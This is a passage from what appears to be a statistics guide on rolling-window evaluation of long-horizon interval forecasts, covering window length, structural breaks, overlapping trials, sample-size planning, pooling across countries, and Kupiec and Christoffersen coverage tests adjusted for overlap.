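So far, the running example has used a window of 100 quarters without justification. A shorter window gives noisier estimates, while a longer one includes data from a time when the series may have behaved differently. A longer window also leaves less data for the test, since each extra quarter removes one overlapping trial. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, describe this trade-off and observe that there is little published guidance on how best to resolve it.

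### Estimation error and lost trials

Suppose again that growth is independent across quarters with variance σ², and that the forecaster uses the mean of the last R quarters to forecast the average of the next h. The outcome varies around the true mean with variance σ²/h, and the window mean varies around it with variance σ²/R. The two come from different quarters and are therefore independent, so the variance of the forecast error is

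σ²(1/h + 1/R).

With h = 20 and R = 100, this variance is the 0.06σ² used earlier, of which estimation error contributes 0.01σ². A forecaster who omits the 1/R term gives the 68 percent interval a half-width of 0.222σ instead of 0.244σ. Its true coverage is then 63.6 percent, which is 4.4 percentage points too low. A 90 percent interval built the same way covers 86.7 percent. Also ignoring the error from estimating σ on the same window lowers coverage by only about 0.2 percentage points more.

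The next table repeats the calculation for other windows. The effective number of trials and the standard error come from the earlier calculation with a known mean.

| Window R | Overlapping trials | Effective trials | Standard error of coverage | True coverage of a 68% interval that ignores 1/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 213 | 23 | 0.10 | 58% |
| 100 | 153 | 17 | 0.11 | 64% |
| 160 | 93 | 10 | 0.14 | 65% |
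| 200 | 53 | 6 | 0.19 | 66% |

Including the 1/R term restores the coverage but widens the interval. At R = 40 the correct interval is 22 percent wider than it would be with a known mean, and at R = 100 it is 10 percent wider. Doubling the window from 100 to 200 quarters narrows the correct interval by only 4 percent but cuts the effective number of trials from 17 to 6. If the series is stable, a very long window therefore weakens the test considerably while improving the forecast only slightly.

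If autocorrelation fades quickly, the proportional loss is about the same, because the long-run variance replaces σ² in both terms (approximately, when h and R are long). The forecaster must then estimate the long-run variance too, which is difficult with a short window.

Under long memory, even a long window may not give a precise estimate of the mean. Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, simulated a persistent series whose correlation at lag k is proportional to k^−0.2. The mean squared error of the sample mean fell only from 0.31 with 60 observations to 0.12 with 7,500. With independent data, the same increase in sample size would have divided the error by 125.

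### Stability, breaks and drift

If the series is stable, the recursive scheme forecasts best because it uses all the data. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, doubt that economic series are that stable. Statistical agencies change their definitions and procedures, and laws and technology change the economy. Giacomini and White therefore favour methods that discard old observations, such as a rolling window.

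At the last origin of the running example, the end of 2009, a recursive window contains 252 quarters. The table below compares it with rolling windows of 40 and 100 quarters in three situations. Mean growth is constant in the first column of results, falls by 0.25σ exactly 40 quarters before the origin in the second, and drifts in the third, moving each quarter by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.02σ. Each cell gives the mean squared forecast error in units of σ², followed by the coverage of a 68 percent interval whose width would be correct for stable data.

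| Window | Stable mean | Sudden break | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, 40 quarters | 0.075 (68%) | 0.075 (68%) | 0.083 (66%) |
| Rolling, 100 quarters | 0.060 (68%) | 0.083 (59%) | 0.076 (62%) |
| Recursive, 252 quarters | 0.054 (68%) | 0.098 (51%) | 0.090 (56%) |

If a window of R quarters reaches back past the break, its mean is too high by 0.25σ(1 − 40/R). Squared error is lowest with a window of 50 quarters, slightly longer than the 40 quarters since the break, because the 10 older observations reduce the error from noise by more than they increase the error from bias. If growth had fallen by less than about 0.11σ, the longest window would have been best.

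Drift adds roughly ω²(h + R)/3 to the error variance, where ω is the standard deviation of the quarterly step. A longer window increases this term but reduces σ²/R, and their sum is smallest when R is √3 σ/ω, or 87 quarters here. The formula has limited practical use because the forecaster rarely knows ω. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) address the choice of window for this kind of model in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*. They ask, for example, whether a forecast of inflation in 2018 should use the last 10 years of data or the last 30, and point out that accuracy is often quite sensitive to this choice.

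Average coverage over the whole test can hide a late break. In the example, 93 of the 153 trials have targets that end before growth falls, so most of the hits come from the old conditions. This makes the average higher than the coverage at the last origin. A plot of hits against origin date helps reveal the change, although a run of misses may come from overlap alone.

The window's length can vary. Giacomini and White mention a procedure in which the forecaster looks for breaks at each origin and chooses the estimation data accordingly. The forecaster has to repeat this search each time, as with any choice of model.

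### An experiment on inflation

Hassler and Pohle tested window length on US consumer price inflation, measured monthly as the change over the previous year, from January 1948 to November 2017. They compared rolling windows of 60 to 360 months with an expanding window that starts at 360 months. They tested all windows on forecasts for the same months, starting in 1988. Otherwise the tests of shorter windows would also have included the 1970s, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of window length with that of the period.

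The table gives mean squared errors for three of their methods. The long-memory model fixes the strength of the memory in advance and fits an autoregression to what remains. The window mean forecasts the average of the observations in the window.

| Window (months) | Long-memory model, 1 month ahead | Long-memory model, 6 months ahead | Autoregression, 6 months ahead | Window mean, 6 months ahead |
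|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.134 | 1.80 | 3.17 | 5.10 |
| 120 | 0.104 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 6.10 |
| 180 | 0.103 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 7.33 |
| 240 | 0.103 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 8.66 |
| 360 | 0.104 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 9.70 |
| Expanding | 0.105 | 1.62 | 1.67 | 8.23 |

Hassler and Pohle conclude that a medium window of 120 to 240 months is a good choice for this series. The clearest result is that forecasts are worse when the window is too short. The autoregression's squared error was twice as large at 60 months as at 240. For the long-memory model, the differences beyond 120 months are small, and some may be due to chance.

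The best length also depends on the method. The window mean did best with the shortest window, because inflation stayed far from its older average for most of the period. The autoregression can follow the recent level, so old data harm it less, but it needs more observations to estimate its coefficients. For daily stock-market volatility, windows from 250 to 1,000 days gave almost identical errors, and only 125 days was clearly too short.

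These are squared errors of point forecasts at horizons that are short compared with the windows. They don't show which window gives intervals the right coverage. A window can give forecasts with a low squared error and still produce intervals that are too narrow if the formula for the width leaves out the estimation error or the drift. Methods that set the width from past forecast errors also need a window for those errors, which is a separate choice.

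### Evidence about a model or about a method

Because results depend on R, an analyst has to decide whether a rolling test should evaluate the model alone or the whole forecasting method, which includes the model, the estimator and the window. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, uses the trials to learn how accurate a model would be at its population parameters, the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data, so the analyst must correct for estimation error. Giacomini and White (2006), in the published version of their paper, evaluate the whole method, so estimation error is part of what they measure.

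The interval that ignores the 1/R term uses a correct model of growth and would have 68 percent coverage with unlimited data, so nothing is wrong with the model by West's standard. With R = 100, however, its coverage is 63.6 percent, so the method is miscalibrated by Giacomini and White's standard. Someone who has to rely on the interval will usually want to know the 63.6 percent figure.

West's theory lets both R and the number of trials grow, with their ratio settling down. It also assumes that the series is stationary and that its dependence fades fairly quickly. The average of some measure of accuracy is then approximately normal around its population value, and Clark and McCracken break its variance into three terms. For a single parameter, these can be written as

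Ω = S + 2λ₁C + λ₂V.

S is the long-run variance of the measure when the parameters are known, V is the contribution of estimation error, and C is the covariance between the two. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the scheme and on the ratio of test data to estimation data, which is 172/100 = 1.72 in the running example.

For the mean forecast error, the easiest case to work out, V equals S and C equals −S, because a high outcome raises the error and a high estimate lowers it. The formula gives a variance of 0.39S under the rolling scheme, S under the recursive scheme and 2.72S under the fixed scheme. Ignoring the correction would therefore overstate the uncertainty under the rolling scheme and badly understate it under the fixed scheme. The rolling variance is low because outcomes soon enter later estimation windows and push later errors in the opposite direction.

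Clark and McCracken list three cases in which no correction is needed: the test period is very short compared with the window, the two estimation terms cancel (as they do for the mean error under the recursive scheme), or small changes in the parameters leave the expected value of the measure unchanged. The last case applies only partly to coverage. Slightly moving a correctly centred symmetric interval hardly changes its hit probability, but widening it does, so errors in the estimated width still matter. For a width set once from n errors and tested on m, Zhai and colleagues' variance factor of 1/n + 1/m agrees with West's formula for the fixed scheme.

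The original theory also requires a smooth measure, but a hit indicator jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the interval. McCracken later extended the theory to require only that the measure's expected value be smooth. For a hit indicator, the expected value is the hit probability, which is usually smooth.

Outsiders often cannot make West's correction because it requires knowing the model, the estimator and the length of the estimation sample. Most forecast providers do not disclose these, as Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) point out in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*. Their test avoids the problem by averaging differences in accuracy over stretches so short that estimation error becomes negligible in large samples. Their proof covers losses that are powers of the forecast error, so it does not apply directly to hits.

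Giacomini and White's approach needs no such correction, because the long-run variance of the recorded results already includes the effect of re-estimation. It allows the behaviour of the series to change over time and places few restrictions on the estimator. The 2003 version explicitly covers interval forecasts. But R must stay fixed as the number of trials grows, which rules out the recursive scheme, and the series cannot have unit roots or long memory. Clark and McCracken add that the theory assumes the window is small compared with the test period, and that there is little evidence on how small it must be. A window of 100 quarters may not be small enough for a test period of 172 quarters.

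Fixing R also means that the test result applies only to that window length. Suppose the forecaster tests the method with R = 100 and then uses all 272 quarters for the final forecast. In a stable series, the interval that ignores 1/R has a coverage of 66.3 percent with the longer window, so the test slightly understates the final forecast's coverage. After the break in the earlier table, coverage was 51 percent with the longer window and 59 percent with the shorter one, so the test would overstate it. The forecaster can avoid the mismatch by using the same window length for the test and the final forecast.

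Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, give an example in which two forecasts are equally accurate at only one window length. A series varies independently around a constant mean β with standard deviation σ, and the analyst compares a forecast of zero with the mean of the last R observations. Their expected squared errors are equal only if β² = σ²/R. If β is 0.1σ, that window length is R = 100. The forecast of zero has a smaller expected squared error than the window mean for any shorter window and a larger one for any longer window.

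Giacomini and White also propose a stricter hypothesis, that two methods have equal expected accuracy given everything known at each origin. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, examine when this can be true with a rolling window. McCracken (2020), in another paper called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, aims to clarify how unlikely it is. For squared errors, two different forecasts meet the condition only if the true conditional mean lies exactly halfway between them.

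The coverage of a single method also varies with the window. With R = 100 and the correct width, the 68 percent interval covers 72 percent of outcomes when the window mean equals the true mean, and 55 percent when it is two standard errors away from it. Its coverage is 68 percent only on average over possible windows. A rolling test can reasonably check that average, but we shouldn't expect a method with estimated parameters to have exactly 68 percent coverage at every origin.

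### Searching over windows and split dates

Since results vary with R, an analyst who tries several windows can report the one that looks best. Rossi and Inoue list studies of monthly exchange rates with windows of 93, 120 and 216 months. They simulated 200 observations in which the null hypothesis was true and applied three kinds of forecast test at the 5 percent level. When they searched all windows from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most significant result, the tests rejected the true hypothesis in 17.5 to 25 percent of cases. When they tried only five windows, the tests still rejected it in more than 13 percent of cases.

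Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found the same problem with the date that separates the first estimation sample from the test period. They studied recursive forecasts and tested whether adding predictors to a linear model improves them. Searching over splits between 10 and 90 percent of the sample raised the false rejection rate of a 5 percent test to 15 percent with one extra predictor and to nearly 22 percent with five. False findings were most common with late splits, which leave few forecasts to evaluate, and the tests were best at detecting real improvements with early splits. Hansen and Timmermann add that researchers may search collectively, if they pick a split because it worked in earlier studies.

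Both papers correct for the search by changing the threshold for significance. Rossi and Inoue calculate the test statistic for every window in a range and take either the largest or the average. For a two-sided comparison of two models, with windows from 15 to 85 percent of the sample, the largest statistic must exceed 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Hansen and Timmermann take the smallest p-value over all splits. With one extra predictor, that p-value must be below 1.3 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level.

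The best interval result can also be judged against the distribution of best results, but these thresholds mostly don't apply to intervals. Hansen and Timmermann's thresholds depend on squared errors, linear models and recursive estimation. Rossi and Inoue's general argument could cover hits if the coverage statistics for different windows have a known joint distribution in large samples, but they establish this for measures such as squared error. They also assume the series is stationary under the null hypothesis, and they found their comparison of two models less reliable at horizons beyond one period. A large-sample threshold would also be doubtful with about 17 effective trials.

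An analyst who has tested several window lengths can account for the search by simulating many series from a model under which the intervals have the right coverage, repeating the entire search on each, and counting how often the result is as extreme as the one from the real data. A cruder method is to divide the significance level by the number of windows. Testing five windows at 1 percent each keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5 percent, however strongly the results are correlated, provided that each test is valid.

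These corrections protect against finding a fault that isn't there. But a forecaster who wants to show that a method works has an incentive to search for the window whose empirical coverage is closest to 68 percent. With a standard error of 0.11, trying a few windows may be enough to find one that looks well calibrated by luck, and a higher threshold for rejection makes poor calibration harder to detect. Fixing R, or the rule for choosing it, in advance, as in step 1 of the rolling test, prevents this search. Results for other windows are still a useful check if all windows use the same origins. With windows of 60, 100 and 140 quarters, the first common origin in the running example is quarter 140, which leaves 113 overlapping trials.

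## Choosing forecast origins and the number of trials

With a window of 100 quarters, the running example has 153 possible forecast origins. Using all of them (s = 1) gives the most evidence but requires a correction for correlated hits. Spacing them a full horizon apart (s = 20) allows a simpler test but loses about half the evidence.

### The spacing between origins

The table below extends the earlier calculation of the effective number of independent trials to other spacings, under the same assumptions.

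| Spacing s | Trials | Effective trials | Standard error of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 17 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 77 | 17 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 16 | 12.5 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.23 |

Moving from s = 1 to s = 5 cuts the number of fits by four fifths and the effective number of trials by only about a tenth. That is worthwhile if each fit is slow, for example because the method repeats a search over models at every origin. If fits are fast, there is no reason to skip any. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, used a step of one to get as many evaluations as possible.

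A forecaster who can fit the model only a few times should space the forecast origins widely. Sixteen origins placed 10 quarters apart are equivalent to 12.5 independent trials, compared with only 2.4 for sixteen consecutive origins.

The benefit of overlap depends on what the analyst is estimating. *Calibration of VaR models with overlapping data* (2019), on insurers' estimates of annual risk, reports Müller's 1993 result that overlapping data do not improve the estimate of a mean but reduce the variance of a variance estimate by about a third. This is because squared errors are less correlated than the errors themselves. Hits are less correlated still, so overlap cuts the variance of empirical coverage by slightly more than half.

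Analysts who divide a long computer simulation into batches must also choose whether to let the batches overlap. Alexopoulos, Argon and colleagues say that the better large-sample performance of overlapping batches comes "for free".

*Risk Assessment and Spurious Seasonality* (Kurz and Mittnik, 2022), however, cites work by Kontaxis and Tsolas that recommends non-overlapping returns for banks' risk measures, partly because the autocorrelation from overlap can invalidate tests on past data. This objection applies to tests that assume independence, but other tests, such as those in *4Cast Lab* (2026), an open-source forecasting application, allow for the correlation. With only 17 effective trials, though, the correlation is hard to estimate. An analyst with s = h can use the binomial distribution and avoid estimating it, provided the hits from separate targets are independent.

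For some targets, wide spacing loses much more information than the table shows. When the target is a single future value of an uncorrelated series, all 153 errors are independent, so a spacing of 20 quarters discards 95 percent of the evidence. Spacing wider than the horizon also leaves some outcomes out of the test. *CastFSR* (2026) tests 24-hour electricity price forecasts from 60 origins placed 48 hours apart, which leaves out the 59 days in between, so it limits its conclusions to the selected days.

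The spacing can also make every origin fall on the same weekday or in the same season. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) issues 30-day forecasts every seven days, an intermediate spacing that gives 48 origins in a year. But every origin is a Sunday, so its one-day-ahead results describe only Mondays. In quarterly data, forecasts spaced four quarters apart always start from the same season, while a spacing of five quarters rotates through all four seasons. The starting season matters little for a 20-quarter average, which always covers five complete years, but it can matter for a single quarter.

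### Sensitivity to the starting date

With s = 20, the first origin can be any quarter from 100 to 119, and each choice gives one of the 20 sets of trials described earlier. Results can differ widely between sets, even though all the sets come from the same history.

Suppose the intervals miss at origins 104 to 116, 151 to 159, 180 to 193 and 227 to 239, and succeed at all others. That makes 49 misses in 153 trials, an empirical coverage of 68 percent. The 20 tests without overlap give the following results.

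| First origin | Trials | Misses | Empirical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 103 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| 104 to 106 | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| 107 to 110 | 8 | 3 | 63% |
| 111 to 112 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 113 | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| 114 to 116 | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| 117 to 119 | 7 | 2 | 71% |

An analyst who starts at the first possible origin, quarter 100, finds a coverage of 88 percent. One who counts back from the last possible origin, quarter 252, starts at quarter 112 and finds 50 percent. Both rules are reasonable. The history is invented, but the 20 results have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points around the overall coverage, close to the typical value of about 12 implied by the assumptions behind the earlier table.

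*Estimating the Risk-Return Trade-off with Overlapping Data Inference* (Hedegaard and Hodrick, 2014) found the same problem in real data. It estimated how much the expected return on US stocks rises with the variance of returns, using periods of 22 trading days. The periods can start on any of 22 days, and one model's estimates for 1927 to 2011 ranged from 1 to 3 depending on the starting day. With quarterly periods from 1955 onwards, the estimates ranged from 2 to 20.

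The choice of starting date also affected statistical significance. For monthly returns since 1955, the estimate based on calendar months was not significant at the 5 percent level, but most of the 22 alternatives were, and so was the estimate from overlapping data.

Kurz and Mittnik show that switching between starting dates can make risk estimates fluctuate even when risk hasn't changed. For each day, they estimated the variance of ten-day returns on the Dow Jones index from non-overlapping returns counted back from that day. The daily estimates therefore cycled through ten different sets of returns and formed a sawtooth pattern unrelated to changes in risk. A bank that set its capital from these estimates would have to raise and lower it in the same pattern. The sawtooth disappeared when they used overlapping returns.

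For empirical coverage, the remedy is to use the overlapping estimate (68 percent in the example), which already averages over all starting dates. Hedegaard and Hodrick show that averaging their estimates over starting dates is also as precise, in large samples, as using the overlapping data directly. In simulations with 1,000 months of data, using overlapping data was equivalent to having 39 percent more data at a monthly horizon and more than twice as much at a quarterly one. They warn against extrapolating these gains to samples where the overlap is a large fraction of the sample.

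An analyst who still prefers separate targets should fix the starting date before seeing any results and report the range over the other dates.

### How many trials a test needs

A planned sample size depends on the smallest error that the test should detect. Let p₀ be the nominal coverage and p₁ the true coverage. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if the number of independent trials is about

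n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The first term in the brackets sets how far the empirical coverage must fall before the test rejects p₀. The second adds enough distance for the test to detect a shortfall 80 percent of the time, which is a power of 80 percent. The formula uses the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, so it is rough for small n.

If 90 percent intervals truly cover 80 percent of outcomes, the number of trials needed to detect the shortfall is n = (0.588 + 0.337)²/0.01, or about 86. If they truly cover 85 percent, n = (0.588 + 0.301)²/0.0025, or about 316. Halving the shortfall from 10 percentage points to 5 nearly quadruples the number of trials needed.

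With a horizon of 20 quarters, 86 non-overlapping targets require 430 years of data, and 316 require 1,580 years. Overlapping the targets reduces the data needed per effective trial from five years to about 2.4, but 86 effective trials still require more than 200 years, plus 25 years for the first estimation window.

Solving the formula for the true coverage shows what the existing data could detect. With 17 effective trials and 68 percent intervals, the test has at least 80 percent power only if the true coverage is about 36 percent or lower. If the errors are normal and the intervals are centred correctly, 36 percent coverage means that the intervals are less than half the correct width. A test on 68 years of quarterly data can therefore detect a very bad method but will usually miss a moderately bad one.

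Some published designs have even fewer trials. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) uses five origins in 1,818 days and forecasts the next ten days from each. With five trials at a given horizon, the measured coverage can only be a multiple of 20 percent. The ten days after one origin share much of their weather, so they do not count as ten separate trials. The training data also grow from 80 days at the first origin to 1,447 at the last, so the five trials evaluate quite different fits.

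### Testing 68 or 90 percent intervals

Lunsford and West chose 68 percent intervals because their long horizons left few separate targets. They argue that tail outcomes are rare, so evaluating 90 or 95 percent intervals would probably require longer samples than they had.

A perfect record over eight independent trials is only weak evidence that 90 percent intervals are correct. Intervals that truly cover 90 percent of outcomes have no misses with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43, while intervals that cover only 80 percent have none with probability 0.8⁸, or 0.17. A perfect record is therefore only about two and a half times as likely with the correct intervals as with the poor ones.

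However, this particular fault is harder to detect at the 68 percent level. If the errors are normal, a 90 percent interval that covers 80 percent has 78 percent of the correct width. A 68 percent interval that is too narrow by the same proportion covers 56 percent. The drop in coverage is larger, but hits also vary more at the 68 percent level, so by the formula above, detecting the fault takes 127 independent trials, compared with 86 at the 90 percent level.

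For small errors of scale, the comparison has a simple form. Suppose the interval extends z standard deviations on each side of the correct centre and has coverage p. Compared with observing the error itself, observing only the hit preserves a fraction

[2zφ(z)]² / [2p(1 − p)]

of the information about the scale, where φ is the standard normal density. The numerator measures how strongly coverage responds to the scale, and the denominator contains the variance of a hit.

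| Nominal coverage | Share of the information preserved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37% |
| 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 55% |
| 99% | 28% |

A share of 54 percent means that 100 hits give about as precise an estimate of a small scale error as 54 fully observed forecast errors. A hit at the 90 percent level is about a fifth more informative than one at the 68 percent level. The two levels rank the same way for small errors in the centre, because these reduce coverage in proportion to the same factor, zφ(z).

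Lunsford and West's concern is well founded at more extreme levels. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated tests of forecasts of the daily loss that a bank should exceed only 1 percent of the time. Regulators used 250 trading days, which should contain an average of 2.5 such losses. In Lopez's simulations, a test of the miss rate at the 5 percent significance level rejected seven wrong models in 5 to 82 percent of samples, depending on the model. The models with the lowest rejection rates tracked the changing variance closely, so their errors were small. But another model ignored changes in variance, and the test still rejected it in only 21 percent of samples.

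In short samples, the 68 percent level can also reveal intervals that are too wide. Correct 90 percent intervals contain all eight outcomes 43 percent of the time, so that result doesn't show that the intervals are too wide. Correct 68 percent intervals contain all eight only 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent if they are 1.5 times the correct width.

The calculations in favour of 90 percent also assume that the forecaster knows the shape of the distribution and can be wrong only about its scale. If the tails are fatter than those of a normal distribution, 90 percent intervals can be too narrow while 68 percent intervals are correct or even too wide, so a good result at 68 percent does not show that the 90 percent intervals are reliable. Someone who will rely on 90 percent intervals should test them at that level, even if the result is imprecise. The same fits can usually produce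 intervals at both levels, but testing both does not double the number of trials, because the outcomes are the same.

### More frequent data

With monthly data and the same 25-year window and five-year horizon, the running example would have 457 trials instead of 153. The effective number would stay at about 17, as with the daily figures earlier, because the sample would contain no additional five-year periods.

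Müller and Watson (2019), in *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series*, make the same point about US data. Their 285 quarterly observations of productivity growth span 71 years but contain only seven decades and fewer than three separate 25-year periods. They summarize the slow movements in a series with a few weighted averages. To capture movements with periods longer than about ten years, they use 14 averages for productivity growth and also 14 for unemployment, which has 861 monthly observations. The number is the same because the two series cover almost the same years, even though one has three times as many observations.

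In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller also studied tests that distinguish a random walk from a stationary autoregression. They found that, over a wide range of cases, power depended more on the number of years covered than on the number of observations. For one of their tests, power fell rapidly when the data were sampled beyond a certain frequency.

More frequent data can still improve the forecasts. If monthly shocks are independent, for instance, monthly observations give a better estimate of their variance, which helps set the width of a five-year interval. Müller and Watson warn that this works only if short-run and long-run movements are closely connected, and can mislead badly otherwise. The rolling test has to check that connection with no more five-year outcomes than before.

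Shortening the horizon along with the sampling interval produces more trials. A few decades of daily data are enough to test hundreds of 20-day forecasts. But these trials only cover the 20-day horizon, so extending a good result to 20 quarters requires an untested assumption.

### Pooling several series

Other countries or other households can supply outcomes that a longer wait would otherwise have to provide. Their value depends on how closely the series move together. If m series have hits with a correlation of c between every pair at the same origin, those m hits are worth

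m / [1 + (m − 1)c]

independent ones. However many series the forecaster adds, this number cannot exceed 1/c.

Lunsford and West have GDP growth data for 17 countries. If forecast errors in any two of these countries have a correlation of 0.5, hits for centred 68 percent intervals have a correlation of about 0.15, and the 17 countries count as about five independent ones. Eight separate targets per country give 136 trials but only about 41 effective ones. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 17 countries would count as about nine, and at 0.8 they would count as two.

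Overlapping trials raise the effective number further, but again by less than the raw count suggests. With quarterly origins and a correlation of 0.5 between countries, the 17 countries have 2,601 trials but about 68 effective ones, roughly four times as many as a single country. The effective number assumes that the correlation between errors in different countries fades as the origins get further apart, in the same way as it does within a country.

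Pooling can also hide differences in coverage between countries. If 90 percent intervals cover 98 percent of outcomes in half the countries and 82 percent in the other half, the pooled coverage is 90 percent, though the intervals are wrong in every country. The analyst should therefore also look at the results for each series. With so few effective trials per country, however, much of the variation between countries will be due to chance.

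### Covering different conditions

A test covers only the conditions in its sample, even if its effective number of trials is large. Suppose that a method's 68 percent intervals cover 75 percent of outcomes in calm periods and 40 percent in turbulent ones, and that a fifth of history is turbulent. Over the whole history, they cover 68 percent. In a test limited to calm decades, the intervals would seem slightly too wide, and someone who narrowed them would be even less prepared for the next turbulent period.

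The origins should extend over as much of the available history as possible. *The cost of ensembling* describes an advantage of rolling origins over a single origin: they expose the method to seasonal shifts, changes in level and different trends. The study also tests a complete year so that fluctuations within the year do not distort the results.

One year may still be too short. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* evaluates 54,720 daily forecasts for each model, from 38 houses and 48 origins, but all of them come from one city between June 2024 and June 2025. The houses share the same weather, and the year contains only 11 separate 30-day periods. Adding houses would give a better measure of how forecasts vary between households, but testing the forecasts in an unusually hot summer would require more years of data.

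In the running example, the targets run from 1972 to 2014 and include the high inflation of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008. An analyst may want to report coverage separately for calm and turbulent periods, using definitions chosen before seeing the hits. Splitting 17 effective trials equally would leave about eight in each group, and each coverage would have a standard error of roughly 0.16. Their difference would have a standard error of about 0.23, so even a gap of 35 percentage points, as in the example above, would not be significant at the 5 percent level.

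## Testing coverage when trials overlap

A significance test of coverage gives the probability that correct intervals would produce coverage at least as far from the nominal level as the coverage observed. The standard tests assume that hits, the outcomes that fall inside their intervals, are independent. This is true of correct one-period intervals but not of correct intervals whose periods overlap. The available corrections for overlap need more data than most long-horizon tests have.

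### Tests for independent hits

Suppose x of the P trials are hits, so the empirical coverage is p̂ = x/P, and the nominal coverage is p. If the hits are independent, x has a binomial distribution. The likelihood-ratio test that Kupiec published in 1995 compares the probability of the record when coverage is p̂ with its probability when coverage is p:

LR = 2 [x ln(p̂/p) + (P − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))].

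The statistic is zero when p̂ equals p. If the intervals are correct and the sample is large, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 in 5 percent of samples. Wallis (2001) recast such tests as Pearson chi-squared tests, which compare observed with expected counts, and considered their exact distributions in small samples. With only eight separate trials, an analyst can simply add up binomial probabilities.

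Lopez, citing Kupiec's work, reports in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* that the test has little power against small errors. With 250 to 500 trading days and losses that should be rare, it generally detects a miss rate that is wrong by a tenth in no more than 10 percent of samples. US bank regulators allowed for this by setting capital multipliers in zones. A bank whose losses exceeded its 1 percent limit on at most four of 250 days kept the lowest multiplier, 3. Five to nine such days raised the multiplier in steps, and ten or more raised it to 4. The capital requirement depended on ten-day forecasts, but the regulators counted losses against one-day forecasts. This avoided overlap but left the ten-day forecasts untested.

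Kupiec's test cannot detect misses that cluster in turbulent periods if the average coverage is right. Christoffersen (1998) therefore proposed also testing whether the hits are independent. Diebold, Gunther and Tay summarise the result behind this test in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (1998): if one-step intervals are correct given everything known at each origin, their hits are independent and all have the same probability.

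The independence test uses a table of transitions between successive trials. Let a be the share of hits among trials that follow a hit, b the share among trials that follow a miss, and q the share among both together. Write HH for the number of times a hit follows a hit, HM for the number of times a miss follows a hit, and so on. In the form that Lopez gives, the statistic is

LR(ind) = 2 [ln L₁ − ln L₀], with

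L₁ = a^HH (1 − a)^HM b^MH (1 − b)^MM and L₀ = q^(HH+MH) (1 − q)^(HM+MM).

The independence statistic also has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when the hits are independent. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic gives Christoffersen's test of conditional coverage, which has two degrees of freedom and a 5 percent threshold of 5.99.

### What overlap does to these tests

In the earlier example with an empirical coverage of 55 percent, 84 of the 153 trials are hits. Kupiec's statistic is 11.4, with a p-value of 0.0007. Dividing the statistic by 9.1, the factor by which overlap increases the variance, gives 1.3, far below the 5 percent critical value of 3.84. By the same approximation, the test without this correction would reject correct 68 percent intervals about half the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

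Correcting the variance does not help the independence test, because hits should be dependent when correct intervals overlap. The invented history used earlier to compare starting dates shows how badly the test can go wrong. Its empirical coverage is 68 percent, as it should be, but its 49 misses fall into four runs. The 152 pairs of successive trials divide as follows.

| Current trial | Next trial is a hit | Next trial is a miss | Share of hits |
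|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 99 | 4 | 96% |
| Miss | 4 | 45 | 8% |

LR(ind) is about 130, but correct intervals would usually give a similar table. Under the running example's assumptions, the outcomes of successive trials have a correlation of 0.72, so a hit should follow 91 percent of hits and 19 percent of misses. A table with exactly those proportions gives a statistic of about 80, so the test would reject correct intervals, and it would reject them even more firmly with more trials.

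Correct conditional coverage does imply that hits at least h periods apart are uncorrelated. An analyst could check this by building the table from trials 20 quarters apart. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, mentions a check of this kind for whole forecast distributions and says that apparently nobody carries it out. The running example has 133 such pairs, but they overlap one another, so the chi-squared threshold is wrong for them too.

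A regression is more flexible. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found Christoffersen's test inappropriate for returns whose volatility follows a regular cycle, and considered a regression-based test instead. For overlapping trials, the analyst can regress the hit indicator minus p on a constant and variables known at the origin, such as recent volatility or the latest completed hit. All coefficients should be zero, and their standard errors must allow for correlation up to lag h − 1. Seventeen effective trials are enough for at most one such variable.

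### Splitting the trials into h subsamples

Diebold and colleagues suggest a way to keep using tests that assume independent data. The analyst splits the trials into h interleaved subsamples, each containing every h-th origin. If the forecasts are correct, trials within a subsample are independent. The analyst tests each subsample at the 0.05/h level and rejects the forecasts if any of the h tests rejects. Dividing the level like this, as in the earlier example of a search over windows, is called the Bonferroni correction, and it keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5 percent.

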